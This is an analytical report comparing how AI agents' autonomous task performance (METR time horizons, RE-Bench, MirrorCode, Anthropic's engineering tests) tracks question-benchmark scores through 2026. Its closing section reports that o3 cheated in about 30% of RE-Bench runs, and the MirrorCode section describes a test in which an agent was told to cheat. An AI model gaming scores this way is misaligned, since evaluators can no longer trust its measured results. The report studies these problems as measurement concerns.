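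Adding longer tasks is slow. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that researchers had already spent several researcher-years measuring how long humans take on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the data were still incomplete. The commenter argues that the cost of new tasks grows exponentially with their length, while the results become less meaningful because few jobs of 16 hours or more are self-contained. METR has since built the TH2 suite, which has longer tasks, but a line fitted to TH1.1 horizons may not predict TH2 horizons, just as forecasts based on the original suite did not apply cleanly to TH1.1.

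### Differences between developers

Google's models have repeatedly had shorter horizons than their index scores implied. Gemini 3 Pro's measured horizon was about a quarter shorter than Epoch AI's forecast and also below the lines in Donahue's analysis and the February exercise. Epoch AI gives the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI 2.4 points below o3's, which implies a horizon of about 64 minutes under the five-point rule. tdko reported that METR's estimate for the June version was 39 minutes.

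The results for the other companies are less consistent. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly twice as long as Epoch AI forecast, and Claude Opus 4.6's was well above Donahue's line. In the February exercise, however, Anthropic's earlier models were slightly below the line and several of OpenAI's were above it. The index used in that exercise contained more agent tests, so its scores may already have reflected the strength of Anthropic's models as agents.

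### What a close fit can show

Donahue's index, like the ECI, includes coding and agent tests, so its close fit to METR's horizons partly reflects a correlation between two sets of agent tests. The fit can help estimate a horizon before METR finishes measuring it, but it can't show that question-answering scores alone predict autonomy.

Individual question benchmarks give better evidence on that point. In Donahue's data, GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.846 across 17 models, almost the same as SWE-Bench Verified's 0.856 across 14. GPQA Diamond contains no agent tasks, so overlap between the tests can't explain its fit. But as with Epoch AI's rank correlations, part of the fit comes from comparing older models with newer ones.

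Release dates predicted these horizons at least as well as the index scores did. In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 16.6 hours in the 61 days between Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 and its announcement of Mythos Preview. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, the same rate gives 3.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 4.5 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three estimates are closer to METR's results than Epoch AI's forecasts were, although Epoch AI could not have used a growth rate that METR published a month later.

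An index would be most useful for comparing models released at about the same time, since their release dates can't help predict which has the longer time horizon. The forecasts ranked such models poorly. Epoch AI's forecasts placed Gemini 3 Pro first of three models, but it came last in METR's results. The revised February fit placed GPT-5.3-Codex ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6's measured horizon was twice as long.

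## Growth over time: when each kind of score rose, and how fast

Language models had made most of their gains on MMLU by March 2023, when the best of them could complete on their own only software tasks that take people a few minutes. The table lists ten models, starting with GPT-3. The ECI values come from a version of the index that Epoch AI refitted with data up to December 2025, so some differ by a few tenths of a point from those given earlier. GPT-3's horizon comes from METR's original task suite, and the other horizons come from TH1.1.

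| Model | Release | MMLU | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9% | – | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7% | 128.3 | 6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 146.8 | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 150.0 | 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 152.0 | 5.9 hours |
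| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | – | About 17 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | – | – | 11.3 hours |

The MMLU column stops at GPT-4o because the test barely distinguished later models. Epoch AI's series ends before the three models from 2026.

GPT-4 roughly matched typical human candidates on many exams, but it was far from human level at working alone. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and o3 passed that mark in April 2025, 25 months after GPT-4's release. By this rough comparison, AI reached typical human level on autonomous software work about two years later than on exams.

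That estimate of the lag is rough and could be too short or too long. METR's testers often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, so their real limit is probably longer than an hour and a half, and agents reached it later. On the other hand, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who are harder to match than the candidates in a university entrance test. GPT-4 was also far below specialists on GPQA Diamond, so counting from the date when models matched those specialists would give a shorter lag.

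Whether agents also improved more slowly depends on the units. MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by only 3.8 points in the next 25 months, up to GPT-4.1. On METR's original suite, the horizon went from 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then to 4.8 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In minutes, nearly all of the growth came after GPT-4. In doublings, however, there were 5.2 in the 34 months before GPT-4 and 5.7 in the 32 months after it. Agents did not start improving when the question scores levelled off. They had been improving at nearly the same proportional rate all along, but going from nine seconds to five minutes did not make them much more useful. (The early part of this trend is also the weakest, because it rests on METR's single-step tasks.)

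The ECI allows a comparison for the period after MMLU stopped being informative. In the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's best ECI rose by 14 points and its time horizon grew 6.5-fold. In the twelve months from o1 to GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by less than 10 points while the horizon grew ninefold. The ECI's monthly growth fell by more than half between the two periods, and the horizon's by less than a third. So the horizon grew faster relative to the ECI in 2025 than it had when the first reasoning models arrived. Each comparison involves only two models, though, and METR's estimate for o1 is imprecise.

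### Question benchmarks on the horizon scale

In July 2025 METR tried to measure questions and tasks in the same units. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* calculated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long each item takes a person. The leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions (GPQA), mathematics contests, programming contests and METR's own software tasks, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

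By this measure, operating a computer lagged behind question answering in 2025, but autonomous software work did not. In March 2025, horizons on OSWorld, where the model works from pictures of the screen, and WebArena, where it can read a web page's underlying structure, were about 50 times shorter than in the other domains. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each.

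Poor tools may explain part of the delay. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR points out that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena. Weakness at computer use also fits METR's earlier remark that models could not reliably replace a remote assistant, who spends much of the day using ordinary software.

#### How a question gets a horizon

METR used the same curve as for its own tasks and added a term for lucky guesses:

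chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(slope × log₂(horizon / task length))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. If results for individual questions are available, METR finds the horizon and slope that best fit them. Often only an overall percentage is public, which is not enough to determine both. METR then assumes a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and finds the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the actual one. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

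Suppose that every question in a four-option test takes a person 30 minutes. The horizon then depends on the model's score and on the assumed slope as follows:

| Score | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 85% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 95% | 10.5 hours | 222 hours |

A score of 95% could translate to a time horizon of either one long working day or several weeks of work, even if no question in the benchmark takes longer than half an hour. METR acknowledges that many of its horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks. It could check the method on its own task suite, where estimates based on overall scores were usually within 25% of the full calculation and always within a factor of two. However, that suite covers a wider range of task lengths than a typical question benchmark.

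The calculation also assumes that questions that take longer to answer are harder. On GPQA Diamond, this appeared to hold for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did almost as well on the slow questions as on the quick ones. METR therefore says it cannot robustly measure the best models' horizons on this benchmark, and it left out individual results with a slope below 0.25. Assuming a slope of 0.6 anyway made the GPQA horizons grow faster than they did when calculated from question-level data. The choice of slope affects both the level and the growth rate in the comparison with agents.

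Time horizons do not work well for questions about videos, because a question about a long film may need only one or two scenes to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR reported no horizon for video.

The human times are also rough. For the mock AIME, METR estimated how a candidate should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR worked through practice questions against a clock. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by people's 72% success rate. Such errors could easily change a horizon by a factor of two but could hardly change it by a factor of 50, so the gap between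 computer use and the other domains is much more certain than the ranking within the main group.

The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slowing, but it warns that benchmarks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on.

### METR's doubling times

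METR's growth estimates vary with the starting year and the task suite. METR published these when it introduced TH1.1 in January 2026:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with original estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

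A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 131 days it grows about sevenfold, and with 89 days about seventeenfold. METR gave no intervals for the estimates from 2024, which are based on the fewest models.

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised those of recent models, so measured growth is faster even though the models are the same. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the new suite better overall. But the acceleration also appears on the original suite, where the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 109 days when measured from 2024.

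The speedup looked smaller in August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time for time horizons was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which meant progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. Six months later, METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

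The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes that Fithian found in METR's data could exaggerate the change of pace, because models gain horizon easily there. The leading models crossed it between GPT-4 and o1, so a trend starting in 2024 includes much of the crossing. But the flat region can't explain the faster growth in 2025, because the horizon also grew quickly after o1 had crossed it. It doubled about every 99 days between o1 in December 2024, at 39 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at 12 hours. With the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be 137 days.

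METR's older suites provide little evidence about the pace since April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol has a shorter time horizon than Claude Mythos Preview, but both are near 16 hours, the limit of what the suites can reliably measure. Kinniment and colleagues moved to the longer TH2 suite and report that capabilities are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### When the index sped up

Epoch AI looked for a similar change in the ECI. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new high on release. It then fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at the date that minimised the error, 8 April 2024. The highest ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024.

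The rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon converts 8.3 points a year to a doubling every 219 days, and 15.5 points a year to one every 118 days. Both are close to the doubling times METR measured directly, so the index and the horizons grew at compatible rates over several years. But the ECI includes agent tests, so this comparison can't establish that question-answering scores alone kept pace.

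The six-month gap between the two dates is also too uncertain to treat as a lag. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the size of the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. GPT-4's ECI could be anywhere from 115 to 133. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fit better than one 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. But Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so growth may have sped up gradually.

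Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results up to six months beyond the data it was fitted to. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The first three sped up, and the curve that fitted them best had one line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate.

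The mathematics index is the most useful of the four for comparing question-answering with autonomous tasks, because it combines MATH, the mock AIME, FrontierMath and results from other contests, none of which are agent tests. This index accelerated, so the change of pace was not limited to autonomous work.

### Explanations for the faster growth

Epoch AI's main explanation is the way companies began to use reinforcement learning to train models in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. This is easiest when a program can check the result, such as a contest answer or code that must pass tests. Companies also let models reason at length before answering and used more computing power on each answer. These changes all happened within a few months, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

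WeirdML V2 gives some support to this explanation. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI says has not been a focus of recent training. A single straight line fitted its results best. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in slope.

If progress sped up because results could be checked, the important division is between work that is easy to mark and work that is hard to mark, rather than between questions and autonomous tasks. Contest mathematics and METR's software tasks are both easy to mark, and progress sped up on both. It may not have sped up on work that is hard to mark, whether that means answering a question or completing a project.

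Gregory Lewis gives a more sceptical explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their time, and the ECI estimates ability from those benchmarks. If new benchmarks cover a wider or narrower range of ability than older ones, progress can appear to slow down or speed up even when its pace hasn't changed. The ECI's formula can correct for this only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts. METR's tasks and the ECI's benchmarks come from the same years, and people chose both with then-current models in mind, so a shared distortion could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that progress really accelerated.

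The choice of curve can't fully explain the acceleration, because Epoch AI used much the same formula for WeirdML V2 and found none there. The choice of benchmarks is harder to rule out as a cause. METR's horizons are measured against an outside reference, human working time, but changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time from 109 days to 89.

Lewis also shows how much the apparent size of an improvement depends on the scale. If ability were proportional to the horizon in hours, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling. There is no special reason to prefer either scale, so it is safer to compare the dates at which models reach a given level than the size of the steps between them.

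### Anthropic's models since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data, reports a further acceleration. It estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate as about 1.9 times, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

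*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine little beyond the AECI chart.

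#### A jump or a steeper slope

On that chart, Claude Mythos Preview is far above the models before it. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could fit the public models alone. It no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are added. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) repeats the chart with several other trend lines, and a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The figure is 1.69 if the effect of using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic took ten weeks to appear. In these versions, the pace of growth still increased, but by about two thirds instead of doubling.

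#### AI assistance or late reinforcement learning

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted.

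*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. When the ECI data are split by company, almost all of the 2024 acceleration is OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then, but it rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may therefore have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. On this account, each company doubled its own pace once, rather than the leading edge of the industry doubling its pace twice, and Anthropic is now ahead.

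The two explanations are partly compatible, because METR also gives other factors a larger role at the start. They differ on what has kept growth high during 2026, and the evidence that could decide this is not public. The AECI doesn't settle the question of lag either, because its acceleration could come from question answering, agent work or both.

### How saturation hides the gap

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was tested on a revised version. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

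During those 14 months, a chart of percentages would have shown question-answering scores pulling quickly ahead of agent scores. After that, question-answering scores would look flat however much better models became at mathematics, because at most 2.4 points remained to gain. Agents would seem to be catching up, but the gap could no longer be measured on the chart. The same thing had happened earlier with MMLU.

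Agents' scores rose about two years after scores on school and professional exams such as MMLU, but before scores on the hardest mathematics questions, those in Tier 4. When the best Tier 4 score was 5%, o3 already had a two-hour time horizon on software tasks. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed the limit of reliable measurement in May 2026, four months before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed Tier 4. Much of the apparent lag comes from comparing agents' scores with scores on questions that were easy for models by 2023.

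Because TH1.1 and Tier 4 both reached their limits in 2026, they can't measure whether the gap has widened or narrowed since then. TH2 gives agents room to improve again, so comparing it with a saturated question benchmark would favour agents for that reason alone.

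## Machine learning engineering tests against human experts

Research-engineering tests score agents and human experts in the same way, so readers can compare the two without converting percentages into minutes. The best known is RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024 with results from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

### RE-Bench

Each of RE-Bench's seven tasks starts from a poor solution, which the participant improves as far as possible in the time allowed. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The others are to write a fast GPU kernel, repair a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) are scrambled, build a language model without division or exponentiation, train GPT-2 to answer questions, get GPT-3.5 to solve programming contest problems in Rust, and predict the best settings for a large training run.

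A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. The RE-Bench kernel must compute running totals over a long list, so that 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. Working through the list one number at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, because it can do thousands of additions at once. A faster method splits the list into blocks, computes the running totals within all the blocks simultaneously, and then adds to each block the sum of the blocks before it. The participant can time each new version and immediately see whether it is faster.

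The scaling-law task gives much less feedback. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can train a larger model for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. Participants have to predict the best balance for a run of 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, but none of their experiments may use more than 10¹⁶, a fiftieth as much. They must plan small runs, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger scale. They cannot check the answer by training the large model.

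To put such different tasks on one scale, METR normalises the scores:

normalised score = (participant's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

METR gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a strong reference solution by the task's author a score of 1. It scores running times on a logarithmic scale. If a starting kernel takes 16 milliseconds and the reference takes 1, a participant who reaches 4 milliseconds has made two of the four necessary halvings and gets 0.5. One who reaches half a millisecond gets 1.25, because the scale continues past the reference. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

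### Time budgets and the crossing point

An agent can spend eight hours on one long attempt or on many short ones. METR used best-of-k, which splits the total time into k separate runs and keeps the best result. With half-hour runs, two hours allows 4 runs, eight hours allows 16, and 32 hours allows 64. An agent with a 10% chance per run of finding a good solution would find at least one 34% of the time in two hours and 81% of the time in eight. But if the solution needs more than half an hour of connected work, no number of half-hour runs will produce it.

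METR scored the experts similarly. For budgets of up to eight hours, it used the score an expert had reached by that point in an attempt. For longer budgets it took the best score from several attempts, so a 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts.

With two hours in total, the best agents of 2024, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. One agent also wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts. Part of the agents' lead at two hours probably comes from reading speed, since experts score near zero while they are still working out what the code does.

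Depending on the time budget, the same agents and experts could therefore show AI to be four times better than people or only half as good. The point at which the experts overtake the agents does not depend on the budget chosen for the comparison, and in 2024 it was somewhere between two and eight hours. If later agents make better use of extra time, that point moves to longer budgets, whereas faster typing alone would mostly raise their scores on short ones.

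Crossing points and time horizons are both given in hours, but they measure different things. The leading models of late 2024 had 50% time horizons of less than an hour. Their crossing point on RE-Bench was later because RE-Bench gives partial credit and best-of-k scoring discards the failed runs.

On PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, humans also overtook AI when given more time. Agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch and are marked on 8,316 separate items. The best agent in the first tests, again built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI also tested people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. o1 was ahead for about the first day, but the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

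OpenAI's MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent wins a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entries. In October 2024 the best agent, built on o1-preview, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By early 2026 the best systems on the public leaderboard won medals in more than half. The test compares a day of an agent's work with the efforts of many people who often had weeks or months.

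### Anthropic's tests, 2025 to 2026

By early 2026, RE-Bench had become too easy to show the limits of the best models. Claude Opus 4.6's strong results on the RE-Bench tasks in METR's horizon suite accounted for much of its 12-hour time-horizon estimate. The most complete record of later models comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models.

In the training-speedup task, a model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and has to make it run faster without failing any correctness test. Anthropic divides the original training time by the new one and treats a speedup of more than 4 times as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. In June 2026 it found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, so it tested ten models again on a single type, with about 30 attempts each:

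| Model | Earlier figure | June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.84× | 3.34× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.61× |

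Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first of these models to pass the human mark, in September 2025. That fits METR's time horizons reasonably well, since a month earlier GPT-5's was 3.4 hours. Mythos 5's speedup is nearly 18 times Claude Opus 4's, and Anthropic does not estimate how long a person would need to match it.

Claude Mythos Preview has three different figures: 51.91 times in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, 42.42 listed as the published value in the June card, and 60.81 in the re-run. All three show the steep rise since 2025, but a 20% gap between adjacent models could have come entirely from the hardware.

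Anthropic's other tasks have similar human marks. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Task | Result | Human effort for a given result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a GPU kernel | 431× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up language-model training | 69.6× | Above 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 29.5 points | Above 12 = 4 hours |
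| Write a compiler for a new language | 85.3% of complex tests | 90% = 40 hours |

Only the compiler task was still unsaturated in June 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer includes any of these tasks because recent models had passed the highest human marks on many of them.

The human comparison here is less detailed than in RE-Bench, which has a curve of expert scores over time. A threshold such as "300 times equals 40 hours" gives only a single point. Anthropic's thresholds can show that a model has outperformed a week's work by one person, but not whether people with a month would overtake it again.

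METR had also run short of hard tasks. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which no public model had solved before. Anthropic reports that the model did well enough that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities, although it sometimes misread detailed instructions.

### Against the best human result

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, compared models against a harder human standard. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps. The best claimed human result is 2,600 steps, but the people behind it could build on earlier entrants' findings, while the agents had no internet access and had to find improvements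 themselves.

The share of the gap that an agent closes works like a normalised RE-Bench score. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, so it closed (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600), or 81.7%. The page also gives most models' results after 24 hours, which makes the comparison fairer because some runs lasted much longer than others:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Time to best result |
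|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's scaffold) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

In the speedrun, Fable 5 doubled its first-day gain over the following week. In 2024, METR's agents gained much less from extra hours than the experts did, which let the experts overtake them on RE-Bench. That weakness is far less visible in the speedrun, but no person attempted it under the same conditions, so the result doesn't prove that experts would no longer overtake the agent given enough time.

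None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, nearly all of them found the same useful ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed parts of the recipe that no longer helped, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version. Fable 5 began testing changes in pairs after single changes stopped working, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

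The results are noisy. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after 24 hours, so the table shows the best of a few attempts by each model.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to test AI agents on software projects that would take a person weeks. It covers general programming, not machine learning. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and study example tests. The 25 programs include interpreters, compression software and tools for biologists.

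An agent passes only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it cannot pass by memorising the visible answers. Epoch AI scores the code on a separate machine that has no copy of the original program. Epoch AI also told an agent to cheat if it could, but the agent did not succeed.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast as an engineer working 40 hours a week. The best versions of gotree are practically complete, but they failed one test out of 2,001 and so do not count as passes under the strict rule that every test must pass.

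An agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without help, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best overall score at 56% in July 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* credits that score to Claude Opus 4.7 and says every model still failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

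MirrorCode's human times are estimates, and models may have seen the original open-source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they did not appear to remember and failed on others they seemed to remember, which suggests that memory was not the main factor. The tasks are also unusually well specified, since the agent can run the original program to check what its own should do. A METR comment in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes MirrorCode as less representative of METR's task suite than MirrorCode's makers had hoped.

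### Small tasks that need a researcher's eye

AARRI-Bench uses much shorter tasks, almost all of which agents finish in under ten minutes. For *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, to write tasks that are easy for people but that agents often get wrong. The 82 tasks cover judgement about a field, independent thinking, practical work, and dealing with tools and colleagues.

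In one task, the agent reviews a paper whose data are fabricated. The last decimal digits of all the results are identical, which a person reading the table would probably notice. Most agents found minor faults but missed this one. Of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code caught it, and the same model missed it in another scaffold.

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in a minimal scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 68.3% of the tasks. Its weakest category was practical work, at 57.1%, compared with 76.9% for independence of mind. Agents that were good engineers with poor judgement would show the opposite pattern. However, there are only about 14 practical tasks, so one more pass would raise that score by about seven points.

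The 68% score on AARRI-Bench's ten-minute tasks looks poor beside a two-week program rebuilt in 14 hours, but the contributors designed those tasks around mistakes they had seen agents make. Kwa and colleagues warn about this kind of selection. The benchmark is good evidence that agents still make these mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how often the mistakes spoil ordinary research.

### Do question scores put the models in the same order?

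Four Claude models have results for both Anthropic's engineering tasks and GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. The GPQA scores come from Anthropic's launch announcements, and the training speedups come from the June re-run. The kernel and compiler results come from Anthropic's April card, which lists only two of the four models.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Training speedup | Kernel speedup | Compiler tests passed |
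|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 3.34× | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 6.55× | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16.45× | 252× | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 30.75× | 190× | 66% |

The four models rank in the same order on GPQA Diamond and the training task. That is also the order of their release, so it is weak evidence for a link between the two abilities. The sizes of the gains on the two tests correspond poorly. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, the GPQA Diamond score rose by ten points while the speedup on the training task grew ninefold.

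The last two columns reverse the order of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On the six tasks in the April card, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on three and worse on three, although it answered more of the GPQA science questions correctly.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both date from mid-2026. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Opus 5 scored highest on Artificial Analysis' index, with 61 points. Fable 5 finished ahead on the nanoGPT speedrun, however, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 judges it to be no more capable overall than Fable 5. Even an index made up mostly of agent tests can therefore rank two models differently from a long research-engineering test. But Fable 5's speedrun lead after 24 hours was only five points, so a different random start might have reversed the order.

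Fable 5's safeguards further complicate the comparison. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that filters checked each prompt for several sensitive subjects, including AI engineering. In Claude Code, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead of Fable 5. Prime Intellect ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, so if the filters flagged any of its prompts, the result may understate what Fable 5 could do.

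### What can distort the results

#### Cheating and lucky measurements

Agents can raise a score without doing the task. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with less than 1% on HCAST, the larger collection of software tasks. One likely reason is that RE-Bench lets participants see how the scoring works.

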